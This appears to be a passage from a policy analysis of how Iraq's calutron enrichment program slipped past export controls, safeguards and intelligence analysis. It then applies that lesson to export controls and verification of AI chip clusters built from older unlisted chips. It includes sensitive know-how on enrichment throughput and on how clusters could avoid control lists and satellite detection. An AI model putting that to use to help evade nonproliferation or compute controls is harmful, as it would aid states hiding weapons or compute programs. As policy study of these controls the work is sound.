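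The entry covers separators built for elements other than uranium. According to a note, a machine that can separate lead isotopes one mass unit apart can also separate uranium isotopes three units apart. The lead isotopes are harder to separate because they differ in weight by only about 0.5 percent, compared with 1.26 percent for the uranium isotopes. A customer who wants a large separator for medical isotopes therefore also needs a license.

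Iraq's R100, R60 and R120 separators would exceed the limit, but the R50 would not, because its single source was designed for 25 to 40 milliamperes. The list's drafters evidently considered such machines harmless, since they wrote in another note that one 50-milliampere source cannot produce more than 3 grams of HEU a year from natural uranium. That figure is too low, because the R50 made 7.3 grams in 1989 with a weaker beam, and a 50-milliampere beam of natural uranium carries about 28 grams of uranium-235 in a year. The drafters may have assumed higher enrichment than the R50 achieved. By any of these figures, a bomb would take hundreds of such sources or more.

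The separator entry would not have affected any of Iraq's known purchases, because Iraq built its separators domestically. Controls on parts matter more. The trigger list of specially designed nuclear equipment covers such parts, and each member applies the list through its own laws. In the United States, the export rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cover electromagnetic separators for uranium and their "equipment and components." The rules list ion sources of 50 milliamperes or more, made of materials such as graphite, stainless steel or copper, and the slotted plates that collect the separated ions.

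The table compares Iraq's main purchases with these entries.

| What Iraq bought | What the lists cover | Would it need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Rough castings of soft iron | No entry | No |
| Hollow copper conductor | No entry | No |
| Graphite below nuclear grade | No dual-use entry | Probably not |
| Vacuum diffusion pumps | Openings of at least 380 mm and speeds of at least 15 cubic meters a second, with a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals | Only the largest pumps |
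| High-voltage power supplies | At least 20,000 volts and 1 ampere for eight hours, stable to better than 0.1 percent | Uncertain |
| Ion source and collector parts | Components specially designed for uranium separators | Yes, if someone recognized them |

The order from Italy for about 2,100 ion source and collector pieces is the most likely to need a license today, but the exporter would have to know what equipment the pieces were for. A workshop that receives drawings for graphite plates and metal fittings may not know, and the customer would not tell it.

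Whether the power supplies would have qualified depends on their current. The stability limit suits a calutron well, but the beams from an R120's four sources were designed to total only 0.6 amperes, below the 1-ampere threshold. Real supplies need some spare capacity for current that never reaches the collector, so some of Iraq's might have qualified. The stable units from Universal Voltronics would have met the stability limit, but their current rating is unknown.

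Governments can set lower limits. A British schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers high-voltage supplies of at least 10,000 volts and 5 kilowatts. One Iraqi ion source at its design current would have drawn 5.25 kilowatts.

The dual-use list has a separate entry for high-current supplies that could power a separator's magnets. It starts at 100 volts and 500 amperes, again with a stability of better than 0.1 percent. The radius of an ion's path is proportional to the square root of the accelerating voltage and inversely proportional to the magnetic field, so an error of 0.1 percent in the field moves an R120's beam by 2.4 mm, twice as far as the same error in voltage. Iraq's known purchases do not include such supplies, so it is unclear what the entry would have covered.

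Iron and copper made up most of the weight of Iraq's purchases and gave the best indication of how large its plant would be, but they remain unlisted. The listed materials include maraging steel and high-strength aluminum, which centrifuges need, as well as hafnium, tritium and nickel powder. A finished magnet pole made to a calutron drawing would count as a component, but Iraq bought rough castings and finished them itself. The guidelines state that trade in component parts should not defeat the controls, but also that governments are still looking for "a workable definition for component parts."

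Adding iron and copper to the list would probably make matters worse, because officials would have less time to review each sale. Some of the tools Iraq used to work the iron are easier to control, since the list now covers precise machine tools.

The suppliers also expanded the entries for enrichment methods other than EMIS. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), which contain the trigger list, include detailed entries for chemical and laser enrichment, both of which Iraq explored. They also list twelve kinds of equipment for the jet nozzle and vortex processes, which had one line each in 1990. These revisions make the list less dependent on which method specialists currently favor, although someone still has to think of a method before it can be listed.

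### Licensing by suspected use

Governments can also use a catch-all control, which requires a license because of what a buyer may intend to do with an item. The 2000 edition of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2000), had no such rule, but it let suppliers apply the guidelines to other significant items if they chose. The group adopted a catch-all rule at a 2004 meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, to give its members a legal basis for controlling unlisted goods.

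Members should now require a license for any item that is or may be intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity." On its face, this covers an iron disc as well as a centrifuge rotor. The guidelines define that term as work on an explosive device or its parts, and use a different term for enrichment outside IAEA safeguards. A licensing officer who suspected only a secret enrichment plant might therefore have to argue that the plant was connected with a bomb, though this would not be difficult for an unsafeguarded plant like Tarmiya.

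Forming the suspicion is harder. The European foundry, Outokumpu and Universal Voltronics apparently suspected nothing, so a catch-all rule would have given them no reason to apply for a license. A government that knew about the calutrons could have warned its exporters, but no government seems to have known.

The catch-all rule would have helped where somebody was already worried. American specialists suspected that the 27 pumps seized in 1989 were meant for uranium enrichment, and under the rule that suspicion would have justified requiring a license even if they did not know the enrichment method. In the clearest case, which was outside the calutron program, Consarc's own warning about its furnace would have been a reason to require a license.

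An officer reviewing an application can ask better questions than the exporter did. The guidelines tell governments to consider whether an item suits its stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. Someone who asked this about the Voltronics contract might have noticed that the equipment did not suit its stated use. For listed items, governments should also obtain a statement of where the buyer will use the goods. Iraq would have given the address of a civilian enterprise, but an embassy could at least have checked it.

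Catch-all licensing could have turned a doubt about one order into a government inquiry, which might have led to the other orders. Without such a doubt, it could not have exposed the calutrons. Members are encouraged, but not required, to tell one another about refusals under the rule.

### Inspecting places and taking samples

Inspectors can find a hidden program even if its purchases attract no attention. Before 1991, the IAEA's routine inspections focused on the nuclear material and places that a government had declared. The agency strengthened this system during the 1990s, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries may add to their existing safeguards. Governments that accept it must describe all the buildings on their nuclear sites, report some of the factories that make nuclear equipment, and let inspectors visit more places, often at short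 notice. According to the suppliers' history, as circulated by the IAEA, stronger safeguards since 1997 have considerably improved the agency's ability to verify what countries are doing.

These rights would have mattered most at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had seen only the areas Iraq declared. Under the protocol, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings. Iraq could have refused or tried to clear a building first, but a refusal would have been a warning, and calutron magnets are hard to move in a few hours.

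Inspectors also began taking environmental samples in the 1990s. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any tiny uranium particles it finds. The result shows whether someone has enriched uranium with any type of machine. This method is well suited to detecting calutrons because much of the uranium settles inside the machine and workers have to clean it out. Dust on their clothes or tools could have reached the areas that inspectors were allowed to enter.

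A single enriched particle in a sample from Tuwaitha could have come from Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel or from the low-enriched uranium it had bought from Italy. Particles with many different levels of enrichment, including some with less uranium-235 than natural uranium, would have been much harder to explain that way.

Wider access would probably have exposed the experiments at Tuwaitha sooner than the production plant at Tarmiya. Tarmiya did not begin to operate until 1990, and its air filters would have kept most particles inside. Samples from inside the main hall might have exposed it, but the IAEA would first have needed a reason to go there, and before the war no government had given it information that pointed to Tarmiya. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government building a secret bomb plant could decline to sign it or submit a false declaration.

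### Finishing partly enriched uranium

The suppliers still considered EMIS worth controlling in 2023. Their decision is evidence that EMIS remains technically possible, but not that any government intends to use it.

An EMIS plant fed with natural uranium would be almost as cumbersome today as it was in Iraq, because better electronics can steady the beam but not increase the share of uranium-235 in it.

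If the feed were already enriched to 20 percent, each source could collect about 28 times as much uranium-235 as it could from natural uranium. The number of sources needed to produce 25 kg a year would fall, in the ideal case, from about 300 to 11. A real plant would need several times as many if its machines were as unreliable as Iraq's, and operators would have to recover valuable uranium from every surface inside the machines. The plant would still be far smaller than Tarmiya and would need much less iron, copper and electricity.

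American specialists warned of this in the late 1970s, and Jafar wanted low-enriched feed for the same reason. How seriously to take a few separators therefore depends partly on how much enriched uranium a country already has. The 3-gram note on the dual-use list does not cover this case because it is based on natural uranium. The main safeguard is to account for the enriched material itself, as the IAEA did with the Italian uranium that an Iraqi study had apparently considered using.

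### The calutrons as a precedent

By 2002 American analysts knew that Iraq might choose an obsolete method, and the CIA used this knowledge to answer an objection in a dispute over aluminum tubes.

In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA judged that they were most likely rotors for gas centrifuges. The US Department of Energy thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81 mm artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the US Army's experts on conventional weapons considered them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation and found no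 evidence of a plan to use the tubes in centrifuges.

The CIA's *Iraq*, a top-secret paper dated March 12, 2002, acknowledged a difficulty with its own view. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had worked on centrifuges with rotors of maraging steel and carbon fiber, so aluminum would be "a major step back." The paper suggested that Iraq might have lost key people, suppliers and factories. It added that Iraq had been "willing to use inefficient and outdated enrichment technologies before," and gave EMIS as the example.

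The statement about EMIS was true, and it fairly answered any claim that Iraq would never use an inferior method. But the awkward choice of material was still evidence about what the tubes were for, and the precedent could weaken that evidence but not cancel it. To use invented numbers, if a centrifuge program would order tubes like these one time in fifty and a rocket program one time in two, the order favors rockets by 25 to 1. If the calutron history persuades an analyst to raise the first figure to one in ten, the order still favors rockets by 5 to 1. A strong prior belief that Iraq was rebuilding its centrifuges could outweigh those odds, but that belief would need its own evidence.

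The comparison was also weaker than it looked, because the two cases had little in common apart from old technology. EMIS was outdated, but it suited what Iraq could make and buy in the 1980s. Centrifuges with aluminum rotors would have required Iraq to import thousands of precise tubes while foreign governments were watching its imports closely. The CIA itself estimated that Iraq would have needed about 10,000 such centrifuges to make enough HEU for one weapon a year.

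A better use of the precedent would have been to ask which outdated method Iraq could now use with the people and goods it had, and then look for signs of it. The Iraq Survey Group later found that all work on EMIS had ended in 1991, although many of the engineers still had jobs that could preserve their skills.

### The shadow of 1991

President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission (2005) traced part of the error to the surprise after the Gulf War. In November 1990, analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, so they estimated that Iraq would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. They then learned that Iraq had been working on a much wider range of enrichment methods than they had thought. The commission called this a "humbling discovery" and judged that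 it had a major influence on assessments in the early 1990s and afterward.

The effect built up slowly. Through the 1990s, the agencies kept reporting that they had no firm evidence of a revived nuclear program. In 1994 they expected Iraq would most likely choose centrifuges if it started again. When inspections ended in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information. When reports of the tubes arrived, they matched what analysts expected to see. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, later observed that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991."

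Even the skeptics felt this pressure. The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, but in October 2002 it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on other evidence that included attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines. According to the WMD Commission, having underestimated Iraq before affected how the agencies regarded such purchases. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main judgment. Energy and State had also been the more cautious agencies in 1989.

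Analysts had good reason to suspect that Iraq still had secret programs, since it had deceived inspectors before, and the commission did not criticize them for that suspicion. Their mistake was to turn it into a presumption and then demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They came to treat contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so almost nothing could count against their theory.

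The commission blamed the nuclear misjudgment mainly on the failure to analyze correctly why Iraq wanted the tubes. One sentence about calutrons in a CIA paper cannot have been decisive, but in it the CIA treated a reason for doubt as something Iraq might be expected to do. The agency did the same when it dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a probable cover story. Jafar, whose program had relied on cover stories in the 1980s, told investigators after the invasion that this one would have been of little use because Iraq already had trouble importing anything.

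## Does the lesson apply to computing clusters built from older AI chips?

Training an AI model on data takes an enormous number of multiplications, which specialized chips do in parallel, often in clusters of thousands. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips. Researchers have also proposed international agreements to monitor or limit large clusters, but none is in force. If officials watch mainly for the newest chips, they could miss a large cluster of older ones, much as analysts who expected centrifuges missed the calutrons.

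The lesson applies to clusters of older AI chips only if three conditions hold. The chips must still be able to do the work at a cost someone would accept. Control lists must omit them, since otherwise governments would have records of their sale. And the people searching for hidden clusters must use those lists to decide what to look for. Iraq's calutrons met the equivalent of the first two conditions and probably the third.

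### Earlier warnings about older chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses Iraq as an example of how secret facilities that inspectors had missed led to stronger inspections. However, Baker's lesson for AI is about undeclared sites, and the study looks mainly at verification through mechanisms built into cutting-edge chips. Calutron parts were the kind of loophole that, according to a footnote to Baker's cost estimate, commodity chips must not offer.

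Later studies do not settle how to handle older chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists them among possible edge cases, with the Nvidia A100 as an example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with built-in features for verifying their use. It leaves open whether an agreement should ban clusters of chips without such features or only supervise them more closely.

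Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. They think inspectors could control the chips they know about, partly because the analysis leaves out legacy chips that lack built-in security. They consider it an open question whether measuring a cluster's power use and network traffic from outside could make up for the missing features. CNAS (2023) accepted that a developer could in theory train a leading model on fewer or older chips, though it would cost more and take longer.

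None of these authors appears to mention calutrons, so the comparison made here seems to be new.

### How the American list measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, lists AI chips under entry 3A090. One of the entry's two measures is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

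Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. In October 2023, it replaced the speed of the links between chips as a control measure, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The density test is meant to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise order in bulk because each falls below the TPP limit.

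The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the thresholds. The upper band covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower band covers chips with a density below 5.92 in two cases:

- the TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and the density is at least 1.6
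- the TPP is at least 1,600, and the density is at least 3.2

Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changed which destinations and customers need a license, but the law firms' summaries mention no change to these numbers. Exporters now need a license to send listed chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also need one to supply companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, wherever the chips go. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that Iraq is still in this restricted group.

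Officials relax export controls as chips age. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the United States would refuse exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips. Officials now judge these applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, such as having the chips independently tested and limiting sales to China to half the number sold in the United States. Exporters still have to apply, so the government still learns who wants the chips.

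### Three Nvidia chips against the thresholds

The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the server versions of three chips, released in 2017, 2020 and 2022.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | 15,824 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 815 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.5 | 6.0 | 19.4 |
| On the American list? | No | Yes, upper band | Yes, upper band |
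| Maximum power per chip (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Chips needed to match 10,000 H100s | 79,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| Power for those chips (MW) | 24 | 13 | 7 |

The A100, a chip from 2020, is still controlled because it exceeds the limit of 4,800, though by only 4 percent. The worry that the control list is outdated is therefore mostly unfounded for chips of that age.

The V100 is not on the list. Its TPP is too low for the 2,400 test. It is high enough for the 1,600 tests, but the chip's density is too low to meet them. Density tends to rise with each generation because manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area, so a measure that catches small modern chips tends to miss large old ones.

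Exporters may still need a license for V100s, because American rules also restrict exports for supercomputers in certain countries. These restrictions can apply to chips below the 3A090 thresholds if the exporter knows what they are for, so, like the suppliers' catch-all rule, they depend on someone knowing or suspecting the use.

### The price of using old chips

Matching 10,000 H100s with V100s takes nearly eight times as many chips and more than three times as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten put a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW, which leaves 3 MW for cooling and other equipment after the chips' 7 MW. If cooling and other equipment took the same share of the power, an equivalent A100 facility would draw about 18 MW and a V100 facility about 34 MW.

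The extra cost of electricity would not deter a government. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the V100 facility would cost about $17 million a year more than for the H100 facility, or about a sixth of what Iraq agreed to pay for Tarmiya's construction.

But the extra power and cooling would make the site easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a study by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which stand out beside a small building. At about a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

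Koopmanschap and Barten express the limit of reliable detection as 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power of that many H100s. But satellites detect the effects of power use, and older chips use more power for the same computing. A facility would reach 10 MW at only about 3,000 H100-equivalents with V100s, and at about 5,500 with A100s. Using unlisted chips to avoid export records would therefore make the building harder to hide.

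This limit is uncertain because it comes from one study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test deliberately hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Finding a building also does not reveal its purpose. Analysts misread Tarmiya despite its visible power supply, and a data center is much more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Those mining sites average 75 MW, more than twice the capacity of the V100 facility. An analyst could correctly identify such a building as a data center, find no record that its owner had bought recent AI chips, and conclude that it did routine commercial work.

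The power comparison also assumes that the developer wants results as fast as an H100 cluster would deliver them. Ten thousand V100s could do in eight months what 10,000 H100s do in one. A rule that limits only a cluster's speed would not cover the slower training run, which is a reason to limit total training computation too.

### Why chips are harder to disguise than iron

Unlike Iraq's rough iron castings, an AI chip leaves the factory as a finished product with a model number, and its maker knows what it does. Very few companies are involved in making the most advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of them. Only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

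Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which they could never have done with iron or copper. But this would not help with chips sold years ago. A used chip may have had several owners, and its current seller may have no contact with Nvidia. A register that starts with new production would include old chips only if their owners declared them or inspectors found them.

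The records are incomplete even for leading chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

The supply of old chips is also limited. Foundries could cast as much new iron as Iraq ordered, but Nvidia no longer makes the V100. A buyer who wanted 79,000 of them, to match 10,000 H100s, would have to collect used ones from many sellers, test them and replace those that failed. Dealers might notice such demand, although no dealer would have to report it. A cluster of several thousand V100s, or one that mixed old models, would be much easier to assemble.

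Older manufacturing equipment is a closer parallel to the calutrons than older chips are. Controls have kept China from buying ASML's most advanced machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC are buying older machines that the 2022 controls did not fully cover and adapting them to new uses. As with EMIS, the older method might produce what the newer one would have, at a higher cost, and keep producing it for as long as the machines run. But Washington analysts are publicly debating the gap in the controls, whereas hardly anyone was discussing calutrons before 1991.

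### Slow links and changing requirements

Comparing chips by peak speed understates how many old chips a cluster needs. During training, each chip works on part of the problem and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. More chips mean more exchanges, and the V100 has slower links and less memory than the H100. If the H100s achieve 40 percent of their peak speed and the V100s only 25 percent, the number of V100s needed rises from 79,000 to about 127,000, and the power for the chips alone rises from 24 MW to 38 MW.

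The H100 can also process 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, which the V100's matrix units cannot do, so the V100 cluster would have to double in size again for work that tolerates 8-bit numbers. These penalties make it unlikely that anyone would choose V100s to match a leading developer. Calutrons were inefficient too, but adding more did not slow the ones already running.

Other changes make old chips more useful. The amount of highly enriched uranium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics and the bomb's design, and it changed little between 1945 and 1990. But the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers improve their methods, so a cluster too weak to train a dangerous model today could become adequate without any new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that agreements will have to lower their thresholds over time, and that training methods which need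 less communication between chips will make scattered or weaker hardware more practical.

Old chips are a poor way to keep up with the leading developers, whose clusters keep growing, but a better way to reach, some years late, a capability that the leaders already have. Iraq similarly wanted only to do in the 1990s what the United States had done in 1945. Analysts should therefore look for attempts to reach an existing capability late.

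A developer can also save computing by starting from a finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above a tenth of that. An existing model is similar to the low-enriched uranium that Jafar wanted for his calutrons. In both cases, somebody else has already done most of the work, so less efficient equipment can finish it.

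### Counting the whole cluster

If a threshold applies to each chip separately, a buyer can acquire any number of weaker chips without crossing it. The threshold could instead apply to the total performance of the cluster, just as the threshold in the suppliers' EMIS entry applies to the total current of all the ion sources in a separator. Scher and colleagues propose covering any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory. Measured by computing power, 51 A100s or 127 V100s would exceed that limit.

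The memory test is stricter for older chips because memory has grown more slowly than speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 41 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, would have more.

Other proposals limit a cluster's speed. Koopmanschap and Barten record that Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. The table converts these thresholds into numbers of chips at peak 16-bit speed.

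| Threshold | H100s | A100s | V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 16 | 51 | 127 |
| Miotti and colleagues: license | 100 | 320 | 800 |
| American rule of November 2026: license | 760 | 2,400 | Apparently not counted |
| Aguirre: license | 1,000 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| Aguirre: ban | 100,000 | 320,000 | 800,000 |

The American rule in the table concerns companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a license for listed chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule replaced,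 also set limits on total computing power. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 high-end chips. The government never enforced the rule.

Some features of the new rule would have helped against Iraq's methods. Officials count linked data centers together, so a company cannot escape the threshold by splitting its computing among sites. If a data center will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Universal Voltronics, by contrast, could rely on a plausible statement from its customer.

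But the total still depends on the list of individual chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum for "advanced chips and listed equipment," and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the license requirement applies only to listed items. Exporters could therefore supply a data center that used only V100s without triggering this control, even if it had far more than the 6,000 needed to reach 12 million TPP. A cluster threshold closes this gap only if it also counts chips too weak to be listed.

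The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer to this, because it sets no minimum performance for each chip in a cluster. It still applies only to "AI chips," so whether the V100 counts would depend on how that term is defined. Converting old chips at their peak speed would overstate their combined performance, but for a monitoring threshold, overstating it is safer than understating it.

Low thresholds also have drawbacks. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would exceed a limit of 16 H100s. An agreement that counted them would have to cover widely sold consumer products. Even 127 V100s draw only about 38 kilowatts, so they could belong to a university department and would not be identifiable by satellite. At that level, enforcement would depend on declarations, sales records and inspections.

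Larger clusters of old chips leave more evidence, but someone has to put it together, and no government did that with Iraq's iron, copper and pumps. The new American rule covers only listed chips. It requires monthly reports on some shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including the number of chips and their TPP. Malaysia, one of the five, may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose both their power use and their imports of graphics processors, which include all three Nvidia models, according to The Vanguard USA. If the requirement includes older models, officials could compare the two figures and ask about a site that uses 30 MW but has imported few recent chips.
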